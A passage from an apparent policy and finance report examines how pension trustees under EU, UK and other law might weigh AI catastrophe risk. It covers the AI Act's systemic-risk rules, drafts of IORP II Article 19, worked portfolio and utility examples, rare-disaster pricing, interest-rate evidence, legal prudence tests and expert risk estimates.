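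Members also learn little about catastrophic risk from a fund's category. A developer that runs its data centres on wind power could easily qualify for a fund labelled sustainable while releasing models it has barely tested.

### The AI Act as a source for investors

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with AI catastrophe than any other law. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, not a danger to a whole economy or market. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such capabilities.

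Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the dangers, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them comply, names four dangers to assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The code therefore covers both the cyberattack and the loss of control, which financial regulators' texts address only partly, if at all.

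Most of the resulting information goes to regulators. Developers send their full risk reports to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets, and the code calls for published summaries only where they help to assess or reduce the danger. Investors can still see which models have systemic risk, because the Commission has to publish a list of them, and which developers have signed the code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A trustee whose fund holds Meta shares could ask the company what it does instead and compare the answer with the summaries that other developers publish.

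The list doesn't rank companies by danger, though. Hacker and colleagues argue that a threshold based on computing power may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people use. They also think the Act focuses too much on single models, since research on financial crises has long traced systemic risk to how institutions interact. If many banks and funds used similar models and all sold at once, the crash would hit every pension fund. Developers' risk reports might not have mentioned this danger, because each model might have worked as intended.

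### What pension funds must weigh

The reporting rules leave open what a fund does with the information. Investment itself falls under IORP II, the EU's 2016 directive on workplace pension funds, which together hold about €3 trillion. Article 19, as Firman and colleagues set out, requires funds to invest in the "best long-term interests" of members and beneficiaries as a whole, and in their sole interest if there is a potential conflict of interest. The next clause requires member states to *allow* funds, "within the prudent person rule", to consider the potential long-term impact of their investments on environmental, social and governance factors.

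This clause covers what investments do to the world, so it goes further than a permission to consider risks to the fund. Because it is only a permission, a Dutch or German board doesn't breach it by ignoring what its AI holdings might do to other people.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to turn the permission into a duty and to add members' preferences. IPE quotes Jorik van Zanden of the Dutch consultancy AF Advisors describing the change as a move from voluntary to "a full-on requirement". In June 2026 EU governments agreed their own version, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The three texts of Article 19 differ considerably.

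| Text | Risks to the fund's investments | Effects on the world | Members' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive of 2016, now in force | General prudence applies | Funds may consider them, within prudence | No rule |
| Commission, November 2025 | Funds must consider sustainability risks | Funds must consider them | Investments must reflect them where funds can find them out, within prudence |
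| Council, June 2026 | Funds must consider sustainability risks | Funds must consider them for the purpose of assessing those risks | No rule |

The Council's version would require funds to consider their effects on the world, but only "for that purpose", meaning to take account of sustainability risks. It defines these as environmental, social or governance events that could reduce the value of an investment. A board would have to ask whether an AI developer it invests in might help someone make a pathogen, but only to find out whether its own investments were in danger. This wording would also replace the present permission, so trustees would have to consider more than they do now, but for a narrower reason. A country could still give its own funds more freedom.

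The Council would also require some funds that guarantee benefits to run a stress test at least every three years, covering interest rates, investment returns and members' death rates. Supervisors could add harsher scenarios, and an engineered pandemic would be an obvious candidate because it would affect returns and death rates at the same time. The test would measure only the disaster's effects on the fund.

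Parliament and the governments were still negotiating the directive in November 2026, according to BILL's *Strengthening of the framework for occupational retirement provision* (2026), an automated legislative tracker. The 2016 permission remains in force until they finish and national laws follow.

Pension funds have resisted the wider wording. PensionsEurope (2026), whose member associations represent funds with more than €2.5 trillion, called double materiality "not appropriate" for the directive. It wants the directive to cover only financial risks from assets that lose value when regulations change. Read literally, that is narrower than the American proposal of November 2026, which would let trustees consider anything relevant to risk and return. PensionsEurope's wording would exclude losses from an AI-aided attack that wrecked the payments system, because no regulation would have caused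 them.

PensionsEurope would also leave out reputational risk, partly because it is hard to measure and partly because it gives outsiders' opinions more weight than members'. AI catastrophe is also hard to measure, so the first reason would exclude it too. The concern about outsiders' opinions is a fair challenge to the whole view, and Dutch funds have gone furthest in trying to answer it.

### How Dutch funds consult and exclude

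Dutch pension boards usually include representatives of employers and workers, so members already have some voice. In 2024 Laura van Geest, chair of the Dutch financial regulator AFM, called on funds to go further by consulting their members about sustainability and basing their investment policies on the answers. IPE describes how Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the fund for shop workers, does this by first teaching members about sustainability topics and then asking which ones the board should put first.

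*Get Real!* (2021), by the economists Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets, describes an experiment in which the same fund let members vote on whether it should press companies harder on some of the United Nations' development goals. About two-thirds of voters were in favour, and support stayed high even among those who expected lower returns. This is better evidence than an opinion poll because the fund had committed to follow the result. However, the vote concerned talks with companies, which cost a fund very little, and members who bother to vote may care more than the rest.

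Teaching members first would matter even more for AI catastrophe, which few people have thought about as investors. But the Commission's proposal would have had funds ask about the EU's existing list of green activities, disclosure categories and adverse-impact indicators. A member who most feared loss of control over AI could not have expressed that through any of these.

ABP, the fund for Dutch government and education workers and the largest in the country, is the clearest example of exclusion. In 2018 it decided to sell its tobacco and nuclear weapons holdings, worth about €3.3 billion. It had set four tests: the product harms people by definition, ABP cannot change that as a shareholder, the world would lose nothing without the product, and there is a global treaty to eliminate it. AI models fail at least three of these tests, because most of their uses are harmless, many people would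 miss them, and there is no treaty to eliminate them.

ABP's later decision, in October 2021, to sell more than €15 billion of shares and bonds in fossil-fuel producers is a closer parallel, because people would certainly miss oil and gas. ABP said that it saw too little chance of changing those companies as a shareholder, and that it did not expect the sale to hurt long-term returns. So even one of Europe's most active funds justified a very large exclusion without claiming a right to make members poorer.

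### Impact as a means and as an end

The law firm Freshfields studied eleven legal systems for *A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), which two investor bodies and a foundation commissioned. It distinguished two reasons investors deliberately try to change how companies or governments behave. Some do so because the change will help them reach their financial goals, which Freshfields called instrumental. Others pursue the change as an ultimate end, alongside their financial goals. Freshfields found that investors will generally have to consider the first approach, and may have to act on it, where it is likely to serve their financial objectives. It found much less room for the second, which usually depends on a specific law, the fund's own rules or members' wishes, with returns still taking priority.

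To illustrate the distinction with numbers, suppose shareholders in the €50 billion fund's AI developer are voting on a testing rule, and the fund's vote will decide the result. The rule would lower the developer's value by 1%, which would cost the fund €2 million. It is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill five million people and cut the fund's value by 30%, or €15 billion.

If the rule cuts the probability of the disaster by 1 in 5,000, the fund gains €3 million on average and spends €2 million, so saving lives is a means to returns. If the rule cuts the probability by only 1 in 75,000, the fund gains €200,000 on average and is €1.8 million worse off overall. The rule still saves about 67 lives on average, at a net cost of about €27,000 per life, or €3.60 per member if the fund has 500,000 members.

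On this view, the second vote is plainly worth casting. It would probably also be lawful under the present Article 19, since its net cost is 0.0036% of the fund and a supervisor would be unlikely to call that imprudent. But the prudent person rule would almost certainly forbid a larger version of the same trade. If the fund could save 6,700 lives for €500 million, it would spend about €75,000 per life, far less than European governments think it worth spending to prevent a road death. The rule would still almost certainly forbid it, because it would cost members 1% of their pensions.

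### Whether disclosure creates a power to act

Critics conclude that double materiality gives trustees no new power, and they are right about the two reporting laws. A developer meets its duty under the CSRD by publishing an honest account of the harm its models could do, and a fund that holds its shares meets its own duty by disclosing that harm. Neither law requires anybody to sell, vote or accept a lower return. Publication can change behaviour, because companies dislike reporting embarrassing facts and members can complain about them. But a trustee who gave up 1% of the fund could not cite either law in defence.

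Article 19 is harder to dismiss because it governs investment. Trustees could already consider anything that affects risk and return, so a clause that only repeated this would have been pointless. Firman and colleagues use the same reasoning about a 2004 amendment in the Canadian province of Manitoba. Under it, a pension administrator who uses a non-financial criterion does not commit a breach of trust merely by doing so, provided the administrator meets the ordinary duties of care. They infer that the legislature must have thought such criteria lawful at least sometimes, or it would have had no reason to pass the amendment. Neither the courts nor the province's regulator has interpreted the provision further in a published decision.

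The argument has limits, because legislators sometimes pass clauses only to reassure people, and both the Manitoba law and Article 19 leave the duty of prudence intact. Article 19 is probably best read as letting trustees favour the option that is better for the world when the financial difference is nil or very small. That is close to what the British two-stage test allows, except that a European board need not show that members agree. If the EU's highest court had to decide, it would also have to reconcile the clause with the duty to act in members' sole interest when interests conflict.

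Even if trustees clearly had the power to act on effects on the world, they would face a hard calculation, because the effects include benefits. Suppose a developer's models speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, but carry a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of a disaster that kills 50 million people. The disaster would kill 50,000 people a year on average, so a trustee who compares only the average number of lives saved and lost would back the developer. A trustee who gives extra weight to irreversible harm might oppose it. Under the EU's reporting standards, companies consider irreversibility when they rate the severity of a harm, but the standards contain no rule for weighing that harm against lives saved.

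## What an AI catastrophe does to the value of a portfolio

Prudence requires trustees to weigh risk as well as average return. When an AI disaster is possible, the better portfolio can depend on how they weigh the two.

### Two portfolios and three futures

Suppose trustees invest £100 for a member until she retires. Portfolio A holds AI companies in proportion to their market value, and portfolio B invests less in them. The trustees estimate a 97% chance of a normal future, a 2% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1% chance of a terminal one. A recoverable catastrophe might be an AI-aided attack that ruins many companies, especially AI developers. These odds are illustrative because there is no agreed estimate.

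| | Normal (97%) | Recoverable catastrophe (2%) | Terminal catastrophe (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | £200 | £60 | £0 | £195.2 |
| Portfolio B | £196 | £100 | £0 | £192.1 |

Portfolio A's expected value is 0.97 × 200 + 0.02 × 60 + 0.01 × 0 = 195.2. This is about £3 more than B's, because A earns £4 more in 97 futures out of 100 and £40 less in two. If the chance of a terminal catastrophe stayed at 1%, the probability of a recoverable one would have to exceed 9% for B to have the higher expected value.

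Trustees who maximise expected returns do take catastrophes into account, since the calculation includes every outcome. But it leaves out how much the money matters to the member. An extra £4 makes little difference to someone who already has £196, while an extra £40 could decide whether someone with £60 can heat her home.

### Giving losses more weight

Economists allow for this by converting wealth into utility, a measure of how much the money is worth to its owner, and averaging the utility instead. The commonest conversion has constant relative risk aversion:

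u(W) = W^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

W is the person's wealth, and γ (gamma) measures her dislike of risk. Her risk aversion is called "constant" because she feels the same about a gamble on a given percentage of her wealth whether she is rich or poor. If γ is 0, she cares only about her average wealth. If γ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of wealth instead, called logarithmic utility.

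Someone with logarithmic utility would risk up to half her wealth on a coin toss that could double it. With a γ of 3, she would risk only about 24%.

The next table leaves out the terminal outcome, for reasons explained below. For each portfolio, it gives the guaranteed sum that the member would value as much as the portfolio's mixture of the other two outcomes.

| Risk aversion | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
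|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (plain average) | £197.2 | £194.1 |
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | £195.2 | £193.4 |
| γ = 3 | £182.3 | £190.6 |

A is better under logarithmic utility, but B is clearly better when risk aversion (γ) is 3. With logarithmic utility, a pound is worth 3.3 times as much to a member with £60 as to one with £200. When γ is 3, it is worth 37 times as much, which outweighs the small chance of needing it. The preference switches from A to B at a γ of about 1.7.

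Risk aversion also lowers the probability of a recoverable catastrophe at which B becomes the better choice. The threshold is 9% on the plain average, about 3.8% with logarithmic utility and about 0.6% with a γ of 3. Two trustees who assign the same probability to the catastrophe can therefore prefer different portfolios, and a risk-averse trustee who thinks it unlikely may still prefer B.

Economists who model AI disasters tend to assume values that favour B. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses 2, and *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses 4. The law does not specify a value, but it calls for trustees to judge returns in relation to risks. A trustee who chose either portfolio after a comparison like this one would have a good record of having done so.

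### Rare disasters and the reward for bearing them

Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* argued that the market already pays investors such as pension funds for taking this kind of risk. Shares have historically returned much more than safe government bonds, a gap called the equity premium, and ordinary ups and downs in the economy are too mild to explain it. Barro estimated the probability of economic disasters from the two world wars and the Great Depression, and found that fear of another could explain both the high return on shares and the low return on safe assets. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) extended the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for GDP, and could match the average premium assuming a reasonable level of risk aversion.

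On this theory, the extra £4 that portfolio A earns in a normal future is partly compensation for the risk of losing £40 more in a disaster. Trustees who choose B give up that compensation, which adds up over forty years. Whether £4 is enough depends on how well investors have judged the danger.

Investors can study past wars and depressions, but they have no such history for AI disasters. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) explains why that matters. It distinguishes thin-tailed from fat-tailed risks. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of extreme outcomes falls at least exponentially fast as they get worse, while in a fat-tailed one it falls more slowly.

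Suppose a fund has a 5% chance of losing at least 20% in a year. If losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of losing at least 80% is about one in 40 billion. If instead a loss twice as large is always eight times less likely, the chance is about one in 1,300. A trustee can safely ignore the 80% loss only if the bell curve is right, and twenty years of ordinary returns would hardly help show whether it is.

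Weitzman argued that people who reason properly from limited evidence can't be sure how widely outcomes are spread, so they end up with fat tails, in which probabilities fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme. He estimated that if governments responded only gradually to climate change, there was roughly a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and any estimate for AI would be at least as crude.

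Under the climate economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem," if the tail is fat and nothing bounds the possible damage, an extra unit of consumption kept for the worst futures has infinite expected value. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify giving up almost everything to protect against those futures. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, stresses that this extreme result requires both a fat tail and unlimited exposure.

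A pension portfolio cannot lose more than its whole value, so trustees who count only money never face an infinite loss. If they count utility instead, the loss can be infinite, because the formula gives a member with nothing a utility of minus infinity whenever γ is 1 or more. The formula would then give both portfolios a score of minus infinity and couldn't rank them.

Weitzman's solution was to put a finite value on avoiding the destruction of civilisation, much as governments put a value on saving a life. The result then depends heavily on that value, but trustees confined to members' financial benefits have no obvious authority to choose one. The narrow view of their duty therefore leaves out the most important figure in the calculation.

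### Which holdings would suffer

Portfolio B is the better choice at higher levels of risk aversion because the example assumes that AI companies lose the most value in a catastrophe. Whether they would depends on the catastrophe.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* includes a case in which the assumption holds. The organisation invests Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is called a pension fund but pays no pensions. In its "AI correction" scenario, spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive. Applied to the fund's holdings at the end of 2025, the scenario cuts the value of its shares by 53% and raises the value of its bonds by 10%, so the whole fund loses 35%. A fund with fewer AI shares and more bonds would do better.

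But in all three of its other scenarios, shares and bonds fall together. In the worst, the world splits into rival economic blocs, and shares lose 49%, bonds 5% and the whole fund 37%. An AI-aided attack that stopped trade between continents could resemble this scenario more than a technology crash, and selling AI shares would then give little protection.

The fund's managers say they leave out some catastrophic but very unlikely scenarios. Their chief executive discussed such cases in a speech published as Tangen (2026), in *The Finance Speech*. He described a depression that would destroy at least 80% of the value of the fund's shares and more than halve the fund, a recoverable catastrophe for which a country can plan. He then said that a nuclear war or biological terrorism would make a financial fund "worthless to us".

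AI shares could also rise in a catastrophe. Chen models a sudden leap in AI that increases total output by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. Investors pay extra for AI shares because they provide insurance against losing one's livelihood. With a 1% yearly chance of such an event, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

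This pricing result deserves some caution because AI agents wrote the body of the paper and the result's exact size depends on illustrative inputs. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written, but the pricing result doesn't depend on it.

This possibility could erase Portfolio B's advantage. Suppose the outcomes are reversed in some recoverable catastrophes, so that A ends at £100 and B at £60. With a γ of 3, B remains the better choice only if at least 64% of the risk of a recoverable catastrophe comes from the kind that hurts AI companies most. Trustees who worry mainly about cyberattacks and market crashes could reasonably choose B, while those who worry mainly about mass unemployment have more reason to choose A.

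Some losses fall on every portfolio. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that when many institutions depend on the same AI model, they share a risk that diversification cannot remove and only prevention can reduce.

### Why the terminal outcome cancels out

Both portfolios end at zero in the terminal catastrophe, so the difference between their expected values comes entirely from the other two outcomes:

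0.97 × (200 − 196) + 0.02 × (60 − 100) = 3.08

Measuring outcomes in utility instead of pounds makes no difference, as long as the terminal outcome has the same finite utility under both portfolios. However bad that outcome is, it cancels when the portfolios are compared. Chen's preface makes the related technical point that models handle consumption after extinction more cleanly if they treat it as undefined instead of zero, since nobody would be left to consume anything.

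The same is true of market prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a formal version. Let M be the value that investors now place on an extra pound in a particular future, which is zero if nobody survives to spend it. The price of an asset that pays Y at some later date is the average of M × Y over all futures. For two assets that pay Y and Y′ at the same date, the ratio of their prices is

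E[MY | M > 0] / E[MY′ | M > 0]

E means the average, taken only over futures in which money still has value (M > 0). The formula no longer includes the probability of extinction.

The risk of extinction weakens one of a cautious trustee's best defences, which is reliance on market prices. Under *Dudenhoeffer*, a US Supreme Court case about employee stock ownership plans, fiduciaries may generally rely on those prices. This makes sense for a recoverable catastrophe, because investors who feared one would sell the shares most exposed to it. But investors who feared extinction would have no reason to sell one company in favour of another, so the relative prices of shares contain no information about it. A trustee therefore can't use the high price of AI shares as evidence that investors have considered extinction and dismissed it.

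The cancellation works only for assets that pay out at the same date. If a terminal catastrophe were likely in about fifteen years, a bond that paid out in five years would be worth more than one that paid out in thirty. That helps a member who can spend the money soon, but not a 25-year-old, who can't draw her pension for decades whichever bond the trustees buy.

### What it is worth to change the odds

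A terminal catastrophe matters financially when a decision makes it more or less likely. Suppose that trustees spend money now on trying to prevent one, and that this reduces the member's final £200 by a penny. Each percentage point of probability moved from the terminal outcome to the normal one adds £2 to the expected value, so the spending breaks even on average if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000. For a fund that would otherwise end at £10 billion, the equivalent reduction is £500,000.

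Preventing a recoverable catastrophe is worth less on average, because the fund would keep some of its value. With portfolio A, moving probability from the recoverable outcome to the normal one gains £140 instead of £200, so the penny must shift the probability by about 0.007 percentage points to break even. With portfolio B the gain is £96, and the required shift is about 0.01 points. A fund that has protected itself against a disaster therefore has less financial reason to help prevent it, although its members would still suffer in other ways.

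Risk aversion lowers the break-even point further. With a γ of 3, the holder of portfolio A would break even if the penny moved 0.0017 points from the recoverable outcome to the normal one, about a quarter of the shift needed when outcomes are simply averaged. The utility formula gives no usable answer for the terminal outcome, because it treats any reduction in the chance of ending at zero as worth any price.

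The required change in the odds is tiny because the spending is tiny, but this arithmetic doesn't establish whether a fund's money or votes could change the odds even that much.

### Counting lives as well as pensions

Jones avoids the infinite answer much as Weitzman suggested, by using the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. Someone who values her life at that amount would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. He argues that Americans made a similar trade during Covid-19, when they gave up roughly 4% of GDP as they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

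His rule of thumb for how much a society should spend multiplies three numbers. He assumes that spending 1% more on safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.01%, which gives a factor of 0.01. The risk itself is 1%. The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption. So

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be justified. That is a deliberately low estimate. His full model assumes that half the risk is avoidable and that a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. It then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

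Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these results. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without counting people who are not yet born.

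A pension trustee can count the expected loss to a member's account. For a member with $200,000 in her account, a 1% chance of a terminal catastrophe means an expected loss of $2,000. By Jones's measure, avoiding the same chance of death is worth $100,000 to her, 50 times as much.

But this doesn't mean her trustees should spend the difference. Jones is describing a whole society that pays for its own safety. A single fund would bear the full cost of anything it did, while nearly everyone it saved would have paid nothing. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh makes this the theme of a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), and calls the danger "the last externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, and the usual remedies are taxes and regulation.

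### Whether interest rates reflect the danger

Relative share prices can't reveal what investors think about extinction, but interest rates might. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the standard account of why people save. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so have people who doubt they will be alive. Lenders must then offer savers more. In simplified form,

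r = ρ + γg + h

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth, γ is risk aversion and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5% and a γ of 1, the rate is 2.5%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 3.5%, and expected growth of 10% raises it to 11%. Uncertainty about the future works in the opposite direction, because it makes people save as a precaution.

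Fear of a recoverable catastrophe lowers interest rates because safe bonds would still pay out when people needed the money most, which is how Barro explains low returns on safe assets. A trustee can therefore see the same interest rate whether investors fear both kinds of disaster or neither.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that either investors were right and AI would not transform the world for decades, or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in rates.

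Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields changed around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

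That is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts if faster progress makes rapid growth or extinction more likely. Taken literally, the paper's model implies that an average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Changes in that chance can't be the whole explanation, because the relative price of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also moved, and that ratio depends only on futures in which money still has value.

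Other explanations also fit the data. Good news about AI may enrich people who own shares and save heavily, which would push yields down, or it may make US government debt look safer. Thirty releases is also a small sample, and the result over the longer window is not statistically significant under the stricter of the two tests.

Theory also doesn't settle whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that a race to own capital before AI replaces workers could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. Blockworks reports that in a later paper he models the safe rate falling almost to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects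 AI to produce cures that money can't yet buy might save more, not less.

Long-term interest rates, whether low or rising, are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Changes in rates still matter to a defined benefit scheme, whatever causes them. If a scheme's payments fall due in about twenty years on average, a 0.1 percentage point drop in long-term yields raises the present value of what it owes by about 2%.

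### Defined-benefit and defined-contribution members

The member in the worked example bore the gains and losses herself, as a DC member does. Suppose instead she belongs to a DB scheme that owes her £150 at retirement. In a normal future she receives £150 under either portfolio, and the employer benefits from any surplus. In a recoverable catastrophe that also bankrupts the employer, she depends on the £60 in portfolio A or the £100 in portfolio B, plus whatever a compensation scheme can pay.

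Before compensation, her average outcome is £147.5 under B and £146.7 under A, so B is better for her even if she is not risk-averse. The employer is better off with A, because it keeps the extra £4 in good times and may not exist to make up the larger shortfall in bad ones. If the employer were certain to survive, or the compensation scheme would pay in full, she would have no financial reason to prefer either portfolio.

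For a DC member, the answer depends on her other wealth. Suppose she has a state pension and other savings, together worth £100, that would survive the catastrophe. Her total is then £300 or £160 under A, and £296 or £200 under B. With a γ of 3, A is now very slightly better. Trustees rarely know their members' other wealth, and the catastrophe might well reduce the state pension too, so the example warns against false precision more than it supports A.

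The loss also depends on a member's age. In the earlier example, a woman saves £5,000 a year for forty years at 4% above inflation. If a crash permanently halves her pot after ten years, but she keeps contributing and later returns are normal, she retires with about 20% less. If the crash comes just before she retires, she loses half. Many DC schemes already move members from shares into bonds as retirement approaches, and trustees could reduce AI holdings on the same schedule. A young member may want the AI shares, because most of her wealth is her future wages, and in Chen's model the shares partly insure her against losing those wages.

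### Discounting over thirty or forty years

Discounting converts a future sum into its value today. Tangen gives 3% a year after inflation as the assumed return on Norway's fund. At that rate, £200 in thirty years is worth about £82 now, and £200 in forty years is worth about £61. Discounting doesn't change the choice between portfolios A and B, because it reduces all outcomes at the same date by the same proportion.

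Forgone growth makes prevention harder to justify. A penny spent today would otherwise have grown to about 2.4 pence in thirty years or 3.3 pence in forty. It must therefore shift about 0.012 percentage points of probability from the terminal outcome to the normal one over thirty years, or about 0.016 over forty, compared with 0.005 if growth is ignored. Weitzman warned that uncertainty about the worst outcomes can easily matter more than the discount rate, but this applies here only if fiduciaries count harms beyond the portfolio, because the portfolio's own losses are limited.

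Long horizons also turn small yearly risks into large ones. A 0.1% yearly risk grows to about 3% over thirty years and 4% over forty, and a 1% yearly risk grows to about 26% and 33%. A trustee who dismisses a 0.1% yearly risk of a recoverable catastrophe is accepting odds that, in the worked example, are enough to change the portfolio, at least for a member with a γ of 3.

A yearly chance of terminal catastrophe works like a lower rate of return. Money that grows at 3% a year, with a 1% yearly chance that nobody will be left to spend it, has the same expected value as money that grows safely at just under 2%. Over forty years, the expected value of £100 grows to £218 instead of £326. The reduction is the same for every investment held to that date, so the trustees can't avoid it by changing investments. A member who believed the 1% figure might sensibly save less or retire earlier, but her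 trustees can't make that decision for her.

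## How strong the evidence must be before trustees may act on it

Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, 0.1% or far less. Trustees who act on this risk may still have to defend their decision in court. The judge is unlikely to require proof that a catastrophe was coming, and will look instead at how they reached the decision.

### Decisions made in doubt

In *Re Chapman* (1896), Lord Justice Lindley held that a trustee is neither a surety nor an insurer of the fund, so honest and prudent trustees are not liable for mere errors of judgement. The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Pitt v Holt* (2013), where Lord Walker, quoted by the FMLC, said that a court may normally intervene only if trustees deliberated so badly that they breached their duty. A member can't win by showing that the trustees could have done better or that the judge would have decided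 differently.

Trustees must weigh relevant factors, ignore irrelevant ones, and act for a proper purpose. Two boards that do so can lawfully reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence on AI.

A good process doesn't excuse every decision. In *APRA v Kelaher* (2019), a case brought by Australia's financial regulator, the judge accepted that the usual contrast between process and outcome can mislead. Donald explains that judges disregard whether a decision later made money but can examine the decision itself. A board that commissioned excellent research on AI and then put the whole fund into gold would probably lose in court.

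Judges have also long forbidden trustees to "speculate", without saying clearly what that means. Donald suggests that a trustee who has studied an investment carefully and can give reasons for it should be able to answer a charge of speculation. On that reading, trustees may consider a danger that nobody can measure, but they would be speculating if they acted on it without researching it.

Donald also separates risks that tend to earn a reward, such as owning shares, from those that don't, such as failing to read a contract's small print. Owning AI shares is the first kind of risk, but not knowing how an AI disaster would affect the fund is the second, since the fund bears the same risk whether or not the trustees understand it and earns nothing extra for their ignorance.

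### Whether a 1% or 0.1% risk is enough

British pension law sets no minimum probability that a risk must reach before trustees may act on it. Regulators and judges use several tests, and a small risk can meet one but not another.

The most common test is materiality. In its *Climate adaptation report 2025* (2025), The Pensions Regulator expects trustees to consider "material financial risks" from climate change and the loss of nature. Materiality depends on size as well as likelihood. If a catastrophe would halve the fund, a 1% yearly chance of it means an average loss of 0.5% of the fund a year. That is two-thirds of the 0.75% that British law lets most default pension funds charge, so trustees would struggle to call it immaterial. A 0.1% chance means an average loss of 0.05%, closer to the difference in fees between two similar index funds. A careful board might act on a loss that small,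 but a board that ignored it would hardly be in breach.

Other tests require an event to be plausible. The British government's climate guidance, in *Part 3* (2022), describes testing a scheme against different "plausible" future climates. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pensions Regulator blog highlights trustees duties on climate scenario analysis* explains that schemes with at least £1 billion in assets must do this at least every three years, "as far as they are able". The law firm Pinsent Masons says that scenarios are not predictions and are designed to depart from conventional assumptions. An event is plausible in this sense if someone can give a coherent account of how it would happen, however unlikely it is, so an AI-aided attack on power grids qualifies whether its probability is 1% or 0.1%.

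The Regulator's phrase for AI concentration, "severe but plausible", is less clear, because an adviser may read "plausible" as "not too unlikely". Pension trustees have no numerical threshold like the one for British insurers, which must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years, a probability of 0.5%. That standard covers a 1% risk but not a 0.1% risk.

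| Test | 1% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| "Provable financial performance" (American Airlines injunction) | Fails, for lack of any record | Fails, for lack of any record |
| Prudently expected to affect risk or returns materially (Florida) | Arguable | Probably fails |
| One-in-200-year loss (insurers) | Passes | Fails |
| "Severe but plausible" (Regulator, AI concentration) | Probably passes | Depends on the adviser |
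| Financially material in the trustees' view (2005 regulations) | Hard to dismiss | Trustees could reasonably go either way |
| "Plausible" future (climate guidance) | Passes with a coherent account | Passes with a coherent account |

The answers also depend on the period, since a risk of 0.1% a year is about 4% over a forty-year career. A trustee with many young members could fairly present the 4% figure, as long as the board also saw the annual one.

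### What experts' estimates measure

The most detailed recent estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to systems that pursue unintended goals. For each kind they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

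A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest were AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

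These figures don't measure the risk of lasting damage to a pension fund, which is what a trustee needs to know. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the value of the world's listed shares. Nvidia's market value fell by almost six times as much in one day in January 2025. Even a million deaths wouldn't necessarily do lasting damage to a fund. Covid-19 killed many times that number, yet the US stock market had recovered its losses by August 2020. Many of the outcomes that the experts called catastrophic would barely affect a pension fund's annual results.

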